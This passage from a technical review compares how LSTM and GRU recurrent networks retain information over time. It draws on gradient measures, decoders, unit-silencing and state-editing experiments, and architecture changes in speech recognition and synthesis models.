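Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduced such gradients to a single number for networks that control a simulated system. If $w_t$ is the average size of the gradients of all later outputs with respect to the observation at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step, the temporal range is

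$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The LSTM had a longer range than the GRU in all eight tasks but a higher score in only one. Five of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | LSTM range | GRU range | LSTM score | GRU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 9.6 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The same with positions hidden | 13.7 | 4.4 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Recall the first value seen | 12.5 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
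| Copy the value from 1 step ago | 12.3 | 8.4 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Copy the value from 10 steps ago | 15.9 | 12.2 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The exception, recalling the first value, plainly requires a long memory, but balancing the pole requires almost none. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt the state at every step from only the last few observations, the LSTM balanced the pole best using only the latest observation. Most of its range of 9.6 steps was therefore unnecessary for this task.

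The ranges are too long to take literally. Copying from one step ago should give a range of 1, but the GRU, which did this almost perfectly, had a range of 8.4. This is partly because the formula measures the distance from an observation to the end of the window, not to the output that the observation affected. In a window of 50 steps, a perfect one-step copier would have a range of about 10.9. Differences between networks on the same task are more informative than the ranges themselves.

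Such differences may come from the starting values of the gates. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, measured how the final hidden state's sensitivity to an input falls with the input's age. Before training, with conventional starting biases, each additional step of age multiplied the sensitivity by about 0.60 in the GRU and 0.83 in the LSTM. This fits the difference in starting retention factors described earlier, 0.5 for the GRU and 0.73 for the LSTM. They also tried chrono initialisation, which chooses the biases so that the units' time scales cover the length of the task. The average factor per step was then about 0.96 in both designs.

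All 360 networks with chrono initialisation learned their tasks within 5,000 training updates, compared with 120 of the 360 with conventional biases. But networks whose sensitivity fell off steeply early in training did not always fail. On a task that required adding two numbers from a sequence of 200 or 400 steps, the conventional GRU's sensitivity fell off twice as steeply as the conventional LSTM's after 100 updates, yet the GRU learned the task within 5,000 updates and the LSTM did not.

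In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) estimated a time scale for each of 256 units from the strength of the learning signal it passes back. The task was to predict a weighted sum of inputs from 64 to 768 steps ago. Most LSTM units had time scales of about 2 steps and a few had much longer ones, while the GRU units had time scales spread over a broad range. With enough data, a detectable learning signal reached back about 768 steps, the longest lag tested, in both designs.

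This seems to support the idea that an LSTM relies on a few special cells and a GRU on many, but the networks' starting values may explain part of the difference. Livi started the LSTM's forget gates near 0.5, which gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, and the GRU's retention factors near 0.95, which gives about 19. Many of the fast LSTM units may have stayed close to where they began, and Livi notes that other starting biases could change the LSTM's result. Also, the time scales describe how well a network can learn from old inputs, and a network may not store everything it could have learned to store.

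### Recovering past inputs with decoders

Decoders test directly whether information is still in the state. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, froze a trained character-level network and trained a separate decoder for each layer at each lag. A decoder for lag 5 receives the current state and predicts the character from five steps earlier. They call the accuracies of all the decoders together a memory signature.

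On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, recall from the GRU was slightly worse than from an LSTM with the same number of units. Koppula and colleagues suggest this may be because the GRU has fewer parameters. Recall improved considerably in both designs as the state grew from 80 to 640 units. State size also mattered in the behavioural tests in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), where an LSTM with a 512-dimensional state could use items from every lag tested, while the performance of one with 32 dimensions declined steeply as the lag increased.

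The effect of depth depended on the task. In four-layer language models, decoders recovered less from the higher layers. In an LSTM speech recogniser, they recovered much more from the last audio-processing layer than from the first. The speech result agrees with Tang and colleagues, who found that changes lasted longer in higher layers.

Decoder accuracy can overstate memory. If the state contains the last two letters, "ng", a decoder can guess that the letter before them was "i" even if the network has lost it. Accuracy also stays above zero when the state retains nothing about a letter, because always guessing a space is right nearly a fifth of the time in English text. A useful control is to train a second decoder on only the most recent inputs and measure how much more accurate a decoder is when it also receives the state.

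A decoder that is too simple can also underestimate how much the state remembers. Koppula and colleagues gave their decoders at least about as many parameters as the recurrent layer itself. Doubling the decoders' depth for the two highest layers improved recall by less than 5%, so those layers had probably lost most of the information that the decoders failed to recover.

### Why the measures can disagree

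A network can remember things that don't help its predictions. Koppula and colleagues found that how well a GRU remembered a character had little to do with how well it predicted that character. It remembered "q" fairly well but predicted it poorly, and the reverse was true of "y". Similarly, when an LSTM's output gate is closed, as mentioned earlier, a decoder can still read the cell, but the gradient of the current output with respect to the cell is close to zero.

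The gradient can also be tiny when the stored effect is large and in constant use. The single unit described earlier, which follows $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, settles at 0.96 or −0.96, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. Near either value, a small change shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step. After ten steps the gradient has fallen by a factor of about 60 million, but a decoder would still read the bit correctly from the unit's sign. Noise would change the unit permanently if it were strong enough to flip the sign, and otherwise its effect would soon fade. The gradient, the decoder and the noise test would therefore give different memory spans for the same unit.

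Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, but researchers can also remove part of the input. *Do End-to-End Speech Recognition Models Care About Context?* (2021) used both methods. Gradients work on any recording but miss nonlinear effects. Removing the context around a word directly tests how much that context matters, but requires recordings with the start and end of each word marked.

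### Reconciling the speech and autocomplete results

Tang and colleagues and Madsen draw different conclusions, but in both experiments old inputs had long-lasting effects in the LSTM. In the "schools" example, those effects came with bad predictions, and on most of the control tasks the LSTM had a longer range but a lower score than the GRU. An LSTM can therefore keep traces of old inputs for a long time and still use them less well than a GRU.

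The results for the two GRUs are also compatible, because the networks learned different tasks. *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition* (2018) found that much of the information about a phoneme lies within a window of 30 frames. A GRU that scores speech sounds may therefore gain little from remembering more. In the autocomplete task, thousands of words can share a first letter, so a GRU gains a lot from remembering earlier words.

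The claim that GRUs in general remember less than LSTMs is much harder to support. The memory signatures and temporal ranges favour the LSTM, the state gradients and Madsen's results favour the GRU, and several of the differences are small. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* found that LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs stored their running estimate of sentiment in very similar ways on three collections of reviews. The task and the starting biases seem to matter at least as much as the choice between LSTM and GRU.

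Tang and colleagues and Madsen each compared one LSTM with one GRU, so their published results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from chance in training. The results also don't show whether the speech GRU had lost the information about the noise after a few frames or still stored it in changes too small to see on the plot. Decoders trained to detect the noise from later GRU states could distinguish these two cases.

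## Testing what the state represents and where

A decoder that detects the noise in later GRU states would show that the information is still there, but not that the GRU uses it. Three different claims are possible about a feature such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural:

- A unit varies with the feature. A plot of the unit's values can show this.
- A decoder can recover the feature from the state. This can be true even when no single unit varies clearly with the feature.
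- The network uses the stored feature. Only an intervention can test this: the researcher changes the state and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

In the bracket experiments, some LSTM cells counted string length. These cells satisfy the first claim, and a decoder could read the length from them, but the network may not have used it.

Silencing a unit is one such intervention, but it can miss units that matter. The seven-unit error-correcting code described earlier still works after losing any three units, so if silencing units one at a time has no effect, that is weak evidence that they are unimportant.

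### Two number units in an LSTM

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched an LSTM for units that carry grammatical number. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" past the singular "car". They compared the probabilities that the network gave to "greet" and "greets" after "car", so guessing would score 50%. Each version of each sentence type had 600 examples. They then repeated the tests with the activation of each of the 1,300 units fixed at zero, one unit at a time.

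Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. A dash marks a drop of less than 10 points:

| Sentence type | Intact network | Unit 776 silent | Unit 988 silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
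| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Only silencing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently lowered accuracy to about chance when the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject. On an existing collection of natural sentences, silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so its role was visible only in sentences built to require it.

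The traces of these two units match what an LSTM cell has to do to hold a value. At the subject, the forget gate closes to clear the old content and the input gate opens to store the new. Until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, though the input gate is still slightly open one word after the subject. The output gate opens just before the verb. The units' output weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. The traces, the weights and the silencing results are consistent with each other, which is much stronger evidence than a readable trace alone, such as the quote cell's.

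### A distributed code in the same network

Silencing either unit made little difference in short sentences, so the network must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the state at the subject, leaving out the two number units, and applied it to the states at later words. On their scale, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always wrong. The decoder did well for a few words, then fell to zero around the second noun, which means the rest of the state now held that noun's number instead of the subject's. Decoders that read only unit 776 or unit 988 stayed accurate throughout.

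They identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Silencing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than silencing random groups of ten did. With unit 776 silenced, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near Pat greet the guy" fell from 68.9% to 39.9%, which is below chance. The short-range units may also explain this result. By the time the network reaches the verb, they hold the number of "Pat", so if they determine the verb, the network should usually choose the singular "greets".

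The network also needs a signal for when the number units should store a number and when they should discard it. Lakretz and colleagues found that the value of unit 1150 rises from the subject to the verb and drops right after. Its weights to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and its weights to their input gates are exceptionally negative, so while it is active, it pushes both units to keep their stored values. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) gives the same interpretation. The weights make this role plausible, but silencing each unit individually singled out only the two number units. Silencing a whole group of syntax-related units did reduce accuracy on sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, so unit 1150 is probably one of several influences on the gates.

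The number units and the LSTM counter are the best support for Tang and colleagues' view that an LSTM keeps long-lasting information in a few cells. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings about the number units also held for networks with other random starts and settings. But the LSTM also stored number in a more distributed, short-lived form, so its memory was only partly localised even for this one feature. Lakretz and colleagues selected the units by their effect on accuracy, not by the size of their values, so the result doesn't show that the cells with the largest values matter most. The study didn't include a GRU, so it doesn't rule out similar units in GRUs.

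### Two strategies for arithmetic in a GRU

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, looked inside a GRU with only 15 units. They trained 20 such GRUs to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), with up to seven numbers, one symbol at a time and output the value. Most of them handled new expressions well, and their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

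Hupkes and colleagues plotted all 15 units of the best GRU for three expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but one of these had almost no weight in the output. A third responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too, and a fourth might have tracked how far a minus sign applied. They also made gate saturation plots, in which some units held their old value much of the time and others often didn't use it. They concluded that such plots give clues but aren't enough to determine what the network computes, even when it is this small.

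They then wrote down two ways to compute the answer. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and puts the outer results aside until it needs them. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. The two require different values in memory:

| Symbol just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
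|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

For each strategy, they trained a linear decoder, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict these values from the 15 units at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values for the running total, but only 0.52 for the bracket values. Another decoder predicted with 93% accuracy at that length whether the network should be adding or subtracting.

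This is good evidence that the GRU's state followed something like a running total, but the match was imperfect. The decoded total changed gradually at every symbol, while the true total jumps at each number and stays constant in between. The decoder also did badly on expressions with brackets nested on the right, although those are easy for a program that follows the cumulative strategy.

The decoders' low accuracy for the bracket values shows that a weighted sum of the units can't recover them well, but the GRU could store them in another form. High accuracy for the running total doesn't prove that the GRU uses it to compute the answer. A researcher could test this by shifting the state so that the decoded total rises by 3. If the GRU uses the total, its final answer should also rise by 3.

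### Storing a sequence in layers of different size

Some GRUs store information in a form that linear decoders can't read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its own previous output as input. They trained five networks at each of six sizes. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

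The smallest GRUs used the same direction in state space for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by its magnitude. A toy version with three symbols and three units shows how this works. Let A be (1, 0, 0), B be (0, 1, 0) and C be (0, 0, 1), and multiply the symbols in a sequence by 1, 0.4 and 0.16 in turn. The sequence BAC then becomes

$$1\cdot(0,1,0) + 0.4\cdot(1,0,0) + 0.16\cdot(0,0,1) = (0.4,\ 1,\ 0.16).$$

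The largest value belongs to B, so the network outputs B. It receives B as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16). A now has the largest value, so the network outputs A. Subtracting 0.4 times A leaves (0, 0, 0.16), so the next output is C. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

The scale has to shrink fast enough for each symbol to outweigh all later symbols combined. With a factor of 0.4, the later symbols add up to at most two thirds of the current one. With 0.6, the sequence BAAA would give B a value of 1 and A a value of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18, so the network would wrongly begin with A.

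A GRU can produce such scales by raising its retention factor as it reads. Ignoring the tanh, factors of 0, 0.71 and 0.90 on three successive symbols give those symbols weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each about 0.4 times the one before. The oldest symbol has the largest weight, the opposite of the usual picture of fading memory.

### Why plots and linear decoders miss the layers

In the toy example, no threshold on the unit for A separates sequences with A in second place from the rest. The unit's value can be 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16 when A isn't second and 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56 when it is, so the two groups alternate along the scale. A threshold on a weighted sum of all three units doesn't work either, whatever the weights, because the first symbol always affects the sum more than the second does.

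A histogram of the unit's values would show several clusters but not the reason for them. A heat map would hide most of the sequence because, with a factor of 0.4, the ninth symbol has less than a thousandth of the first one's magnitude.

The trained GRUs were just as hard to decode. For the 64-unit networks, a linear decoder recovered only 1% of whole sequences from the final state, and a small neural network recovered 4%. A decoder designed to peel off the layers recovered 97%, so the state did contain the information. The standard decoders alone would have suggested that the GRU had lost nearly all of it.

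### The interventions on the repeating GRUs

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesised that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace, a separate set of directions in the state. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. Then they replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence's state and let the GRU continue from the edited state. If the hypothesis was right, the GRU should have repeated the original sequence with only the symbols at those positions replaced by the other sequence's. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

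These attempts failed on the smallest networks, and a plot of the gates led to the next idea. In a 1,024-unit GRU, groups of gates closed sharply at different times, freezing different units for different positions. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested a change of scale.

To test this idea, they learned one vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position, and replaced symbol $a$ at position $j$ with symbol $b$ by editing the state:

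$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_b - e_a)$$

In the toy example, changing the A in BAC to C means adding 0.4 times (C − A). The state becomes (0, 1, 0.56), which unpeels to B, C, C as intended. The table shows how often each intervention produced the right sequence in the trained GRUs:

| Units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
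| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy dropped to 21% when the parameters that fit the scale to the position were held constant, so the edit needs the right magnitudes to work.

The last column also shows that a successful intervention doesn't rule out a different description of the same network. Editing by magnitude worked even in the largest GRUs, which had separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because all their GRUs close gates in order as they read, so a learned scale for each unit can imitate the sharper pattern.

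If an intervention is flexible enough, its success is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm being tested. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's state and an algorithm's variables can be any non-linear function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights. The edit by magnitude is much more restricted, since it uses the same vector for a symbol at every position and a simple formula for the scale. It also failed, as it should, on other GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained with only a constant filler symbol as input while repeating, which makes peeling impossible. The edit worked only 41% of the time on those with 64 units.

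With 64 units, these other GRUs solved the task perfectly. A linear decoder recovered 89% of their sequences, and exchanging pair subspaces worked 95% of the time. Lack of space alone therefore doesn't explain the layered code, since GRUs of the same size learned a mostly linear code or a layered one depending on whether they received their own outputs. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn layered codes too, but they studied only GRUs because an LSTM has two state vectors to edit.

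### Differences between designs, tasks and training runs

The difference between LSTMs and GRUs may be small compared with how much one change to the task can alter a GRU's code. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compared the two on a simple prediction problem. A point moves at random on a grid but has to reach a fixed goal after 20 steps, and the network reads up to eight moves and predicts the next. The three versions of the task have a single goal, two possible goals, or obstacles. The study trained 60 networks, one for each combination of cell type (LSTM or GRU), one or two layers, five widths and three task versions.

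To compare two networks, the study averaged each network's hidden states over all paths that reached the same place at the same time, then measured how similarly the networks arranged these averages. Within each version of the task, LSTMs and GRUs of all sizes arranged them in nearly the same way. In PCA plots, the states of both cell types formed an almost flat dome when the task had one goal and a bowl when it had two.

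The study used only one run per combination, and averaging over paths removes some differences. Its similarity measure, linear centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations, so the result doesn't show whether LSTM codes are more localised. Linear decoders recovered position and time almost perfectly, but these features accounted for only 48–79% of the variance in the averaged states, so even a fully decodable feature may be only part of what the state contains.

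Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found clearer differences between designs in a much larger study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs, with 30 random starts for every configuration. Networks of the same design tended to have similar arrangements of states, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one of the same design more than a trained one of another. Differences in arrangement can therefore come from a design's equations rather than from anything the network learned.

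The networks used their states in much more similar ways. In one task, each network had to remember the latest value, −1 or +1, on each of three inputs. All the designs typically solved it with eight stable states, one for each combination of values, at the corners of a distorted cube. They also had similar unstable points between the corners, which help move the state from one corner to another when an input changes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the geometry depends on the design, but the underlying computation is often the same.

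### LSTMs that learned different solutions

A network's random starting weights can matter as much as its design. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave LSTMs and GRUs of about equal size a series of shuffles of five objects. After each shuffle, the network had to output which of the 120 possible orders the objects were in. During training, the networks passed through stages in which they could narrow the order down to a group of possibilities but not choose within it. For example, a network that narrows the order down to 60 possibilities has tracked only whether the total number of swaps was even or odd. When three possibilities remain, the network is right about a third of the time.

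| Run | LSTM: orders left open at each stage | LSTM: final accuracy | GRU: orders left open at each stage | GRU: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 10, 2 | 50.0% | 60, 12, 3 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 24, 6, 2 | 100.0% | 60, 12, 3 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 60, 4 | 48.7% | 60, 12, 3 | 33.2% |

The three LSTMs took three different routes, while the three GRUs took the same one. The designs could really differ here, but three runs of each are too few to be sure. The learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights, had a larger effect than the design. At a rate about three times higher, all three GRUs stayed at the even-or-odd stage and got 2–4% of the orders right.

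Zhang and Li then tested where the networks stored this information, using a simpler task with 60 possible orders. All six networks went through a stage in which they could identify the order only to within a group of three, out of 20 such groups. For each network, Zhang and Li found the few directions in the state that best separated the groups. Halfway through a sequence, they replaced the state's components along those directions with components from another sequence, then ran the network on the rest of the original input. For the next 50 steps, 90.0–99.9% of predictions matched the group from the other sequence, updated by the shuffles after the replacement. Replacing all the other components instead usually left the original group unchanged.

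The information occupied three directions in all three GRUs and one LSTM, and seven in the other two LSTMs. In the four networks that used three directions, the average states of the 20 groups lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Such a code can still be spread across the whole layer.

The same experiments show that a decoder can read information the network hardly uses. Zhang and Li trained linear decoders on the raw unit values and on values standardised to equal variance, and both were accurate. Exchanging the state along the raw decoders' directions transferred the group to later predictions. But standardising could lead a decoder to pick directions with little variance and little effect on the output. Standardising is still useful for comparing plots, but an intervention based on it can change the wrong part of the state.

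The difference between LSTMs and GRUs is therefore not consistently larger than the differences between tasks or training runs. It was small on the grid but clear in the geometry of the 2,880-network populations. On the shuffling tasks, differences between LSTM runs were at least as large as some differences between LSTMs and GRUs. None of these studies used speech, so the difference could be larger in the networks of Tang and colleagues.

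### Testing the speech networks

Lakretz and colleagues' method of silencing one unit at a time would work on a speech recogniser. A network with four layers of 512 units would need 2,048 test runs, each measuring how much worse the network scores each speech sound with one unit silenced. Silencing the 5, 10, 20 and 50 most important units together, and random groups of the same sizes for comparison, would then show how concentrated the information is. The researcher should choose the important units on one set of utterances and test them on another.

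Setting units to zero would bias this comparison. Judging by the histograms from the speech experiment, zero is an ordinary value for a typical LSTM cell but an unusual one for many GRU units, and this alone could make the GRU seem to depend more on each unit. Replacing each value with the same unit's value from a randomly chosen frame avoids this problem.

A researcher can test the "few strongly active cells" even more directly in the noise experiment by running the LSTM on the clean and the noisy recording, then copying the most strongly changed cells from the clean run into the noisy one 50 frames after the noise. If copying five cells brings the later outputs back to those of the clean run, these cells carried the lasting effect. If the outputs stay different until the researcher has copied hundreds, the effect was distributed, even if five cells stood out in the plot. If the later outputs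 were the same in both runs before any copying, the LSTM still held a trace of the noise, but the trace did not affect those outputs.

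## Changing the network on the strength of a picture

Tang and colleagues redesigned their networks to fit what they had seen in the plots, rather than silencing units or training decoders, and then checked whether the speech recognisers made fewer errors. Both changes they tried lowered the error rate. That improvement is useful whatever its cause, but it supports their account of memory only if it came from better memory.

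### The lazy cell update

An ordinary LSTM updates its cell first and computes its output from the new value. A GRU updates its state as the last step. Tang and colleagues moved the LSTM's cell update to the end too, in the last recurrent layer only, and called this a lazy cell update. They show the new order in a diagram. In the notation used here, with $p_o$ for the peephole weights, the most direct version is

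$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + p_o \odot c_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$$

In an ordinary LSTM, the third line comes first, and the other two use $c_t$ instead of $c_{t-1}$.

Suppose a cell is at 0 with its output gate fully open, and the network writes a 1 into it at frame 20. The ordinary LSTM's output rises to 0.76 at frame 20, and the lazy LSTM's output does so at frame 21. In the lazy LSTM, the current frame can affect the current output only by opening or closing the output gate.

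The last column converts the gains into words, using the earlier estimate of 17,400 words in the test data:

| Recurrent layers | Ordinary LSTM | Lazy LSTM | GRU | Errors avoided by the lazy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.96% | 10.18% | 10.76% | 136 |
| 2 | 9.97% | 9.48% | 9.47% | 85 |
| 4 | 9.67% | 9.10% | 9.32% | 99 |

There were no repeated runs, but another experiment indicates how much results vary by chance. Ravanelli, Brakel and colleagues (2017), in *Improving speech recognition by revising gated recurrent units*, trained each of their designs at least five times from different random starts. On a harder test, with word error rates of about 18–30%, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the error rate, it would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points here, and about 1.4 times that for the difference between two single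 runs. The gains of 0.49 to 0.78 points at all three depths are therefore probably not due to chance.

### Whether shorter memory explains the gain

The t-SNE path of the lazy LSTM was less smooth than that of the ordinary LSTM. Tang and colleagues concluded that the GRU's short memory is closely related to the lazy update and is "possibly an important factor" in the GRU's good performance.

However, changing the order doesn't shorten memory by itself. If both LSTMs had the same gate values and candidates at every frame, their cell states would be identical, and so would the plotted paths. The path must therefore have become rougher because training led to different gate values or candidates. The differences may have included lower forget gates, but larger candidates could also make a path rougher. Tang and colleagues don't report the gate values or measure the memory span, and the smoothness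 of a t-SNE path is a poor substitute for either.

The lazy LSTM also did better than the GRU with one and four layers. With one layer, it improved on the ordinary LSTM by 0.78 points, but the ordinary LSTM had been only 0.20 points behind the GRU. If long memory had been the LSTM's only disadvantage, making it more like a GRU should have made it only as good as the GRU, so something else probably contributed.

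The new order changes several things besides the path:

- The output uses cell contents that are one frame older.
- The error at a frame no longer gives a direct learning signal to that frame's input and forget gates. These gates learn only from errors at later frames.
- If the candidate reads the newly computed $h_t$, as it does in Tang and colleagues' GRU equations, the output gate also works as a reset gate.

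Timing can greatly affect accuracy on this corpus. In *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition*, an LSTM that read four more frames before classifying each frame misclassified 32.43% of frames, down from 43.45%. The lazy update shifts timing the other way, by delaying new content, so timing alone is unlikely to explain its gain. An ordinary LSTM with its output shifted by a frame would still be worth testing.

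### Limiting memory without changing the order

A cleaner test would limit the retention factor directly and leave the order of the updates alone. Zegers and Van hamme (2018), in *Memory Time Span in LSTMs for Multi-Speaker Source Separation*, did this by multiplying every forget gate by a constant $a$ below 1:

$$c_t = a\,f_t \odot c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$$

With $a = 0.98$, a stored value loses at least half its size every 34 frames, however far the forget gate opens.

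Their networks separated the voices of two people speaking at once. Performance fell rapidly when the time constant set by $a$ was below 100 milliseconds. Longer time constants kept improving the results, unless the network also received a description of each speaker's voice as input, in which case performance stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the network used its longer memory mainly to track the speakers.

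Two details of their method also matter for speech recognition. The limit has to apply during training, because a network that loses its memory only at test time fails in ways that have little to do with how much memory the task requires. In one comparison of two networks tested without memory, the one trained with memory performed 2.0 decibels worse. Information might also bypass the limit by passing through the hidden state and back into the cell. Cutting those connections barely changed the shape of the results, so this route seemed to matter little.

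To test the lazy update, a researcher could train LSTMs with both orders and four limits on retention (none, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9), using five random starts for each combination, or 40 networks. If short memory causes the gain, an ordinary LSTM with a suitable limit should improve about as much as the lazy one did, and adding the lazy update to it should help little. If the gain comes from something else in the new order, the lazy LSTM should do better at every limit. A limit of 0.9 also keeps the cell's value below 10, so the comparison should include an LSTM with cell values clipped at 10 but no limit on retention. The researcher could also use decoders to check whether the lazy LSTM retains less about earlier frames.

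There is already some evidence on whether LSTMs recognise speech better with less memory. *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition* used three-layer LSTMs of 512 units on the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. A network trained and tested with only 40 frames of input per decision, nearly half of them after the frame being classified, misclassified 31.30% of frames, compared with 28.59% without the limit. Zegers and Van hamme (2020), in *Analysis of memory in LSTM-RNNs for source separation*, describe an earlier experiment by Mohamed and colleagues in which word error rates stopped improving fairly soon as the memory span grew. That suggests that speech recognition needs little long-term memory, but not that long-term memory does any harm.

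Practical experience gives some support to the idea of harm. In *About chunk width and context in LSTM*, Li (2017) asked the developers of Kaldi how much earlier audio a recogniser should receive. Daniel Povey, Kaldi's lead developer, replied that more audio improves the results up to a point and then worsens them, at least without a setting called decay-time. But these networks had trained on short chunks of audio, so a very long context also differed from their training data. Povey later explained that decay-time is meant to stop gradients from growing out of control during training, although its name suggests a limit on memory.

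### Shortcut connections

The second change came from plots that Karpathy and colleagues had made of gates in networks trained on text. Tang and colleagues noted that the gates in the higher layers showed similar patterns, and inferred that each higher layer mostly makes a small correction to what it receives. They therefore added shortcut connections that carry information past the gated units, so that the units only have to learn the correction, known as the residual. Such connections had already worked well in image recognition.

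The LSTM's error rate fell by 0.14 points at both four and six layers, and the GRU's fell by 0.09 points at four layers and 0.22 at six. Each gain amounts to between 16 and 38 words and could easily come from chance in training. All four error rates fell, which would happen about one time in sixteen if the shortcuts made no difference.

Shortcuts may help even if the inference from the gates is wrong. *Layer Trajectory LSTM* (2018) explains that deep stacks of LSTM layers are hard to train because gradients vanish on the way down, and that shortcuts between layers reduce this problem. This benefit should not depend on whether the gates in different layers look alike. Tang and colleagues also observed that the t-SNE paths of different layers became more consistent, but this would be likely under either explanation because shortcuts copy information from layer to layer.

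### Forget gates in speech synthesis

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, similarly tried to simplify the LSTM. Their network turned a description of a text into acoustic values from which a program generates speech, with one step for every 5 milliseconds of speech. They plotted the average of its 256 forget gates and found peaks at the boundaries between phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. So, on average, the cells kept the largest share of their old values there.

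The network's input gave the identity of each phoneme and the position of the current frame within it, so the network didn't have to discover these boundaries. Wu and King acknowledge that this makes the peaks unsurprising. The gates could have followed the input without using any memory.

Wu and King also compared every cell with the first of the acoustic values that the network had to predict. The best match, cell 120, had a correlation of 0.9. Picking the best of 256 cells inflates this figure. If the recording contained only about eight effectively independent stretches, the best cell would typically match this well by chance. They don't specify how much speech they used, but the match is probably real. The network computes its predictions from this layer, so some cells are likely to resemble the predictions, whatever information they store.

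The evidence for a simpler unit came from removing parts of the LSTM and retraining it. Without the forget gate, so that $f$ was always 1, a standard measure of spectral error rose from 4.14 to 4.68 decibels, and listeners preferred the full LSTM by 74.3% to 20.3%. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the peephole connections made no significant difference to listeners. Wu and King then combined these removals in a unit with only a forget gate:

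$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde{c}_t \odot (1-f_t), \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t)$$

This halved the number of weights in the recurrent layer and cut the time to generate 142 utterances from 214 to 154 seconds. Listeners had no significant preference between the simplified network and the full LSTM. The simplified network's cell takes a weighted average, as a GRU does, so its values stay between −1 and 1. Good synthesis therefore didn't depend on the large cell values that Tang and colleagues consider central to how an LSTM represents information.

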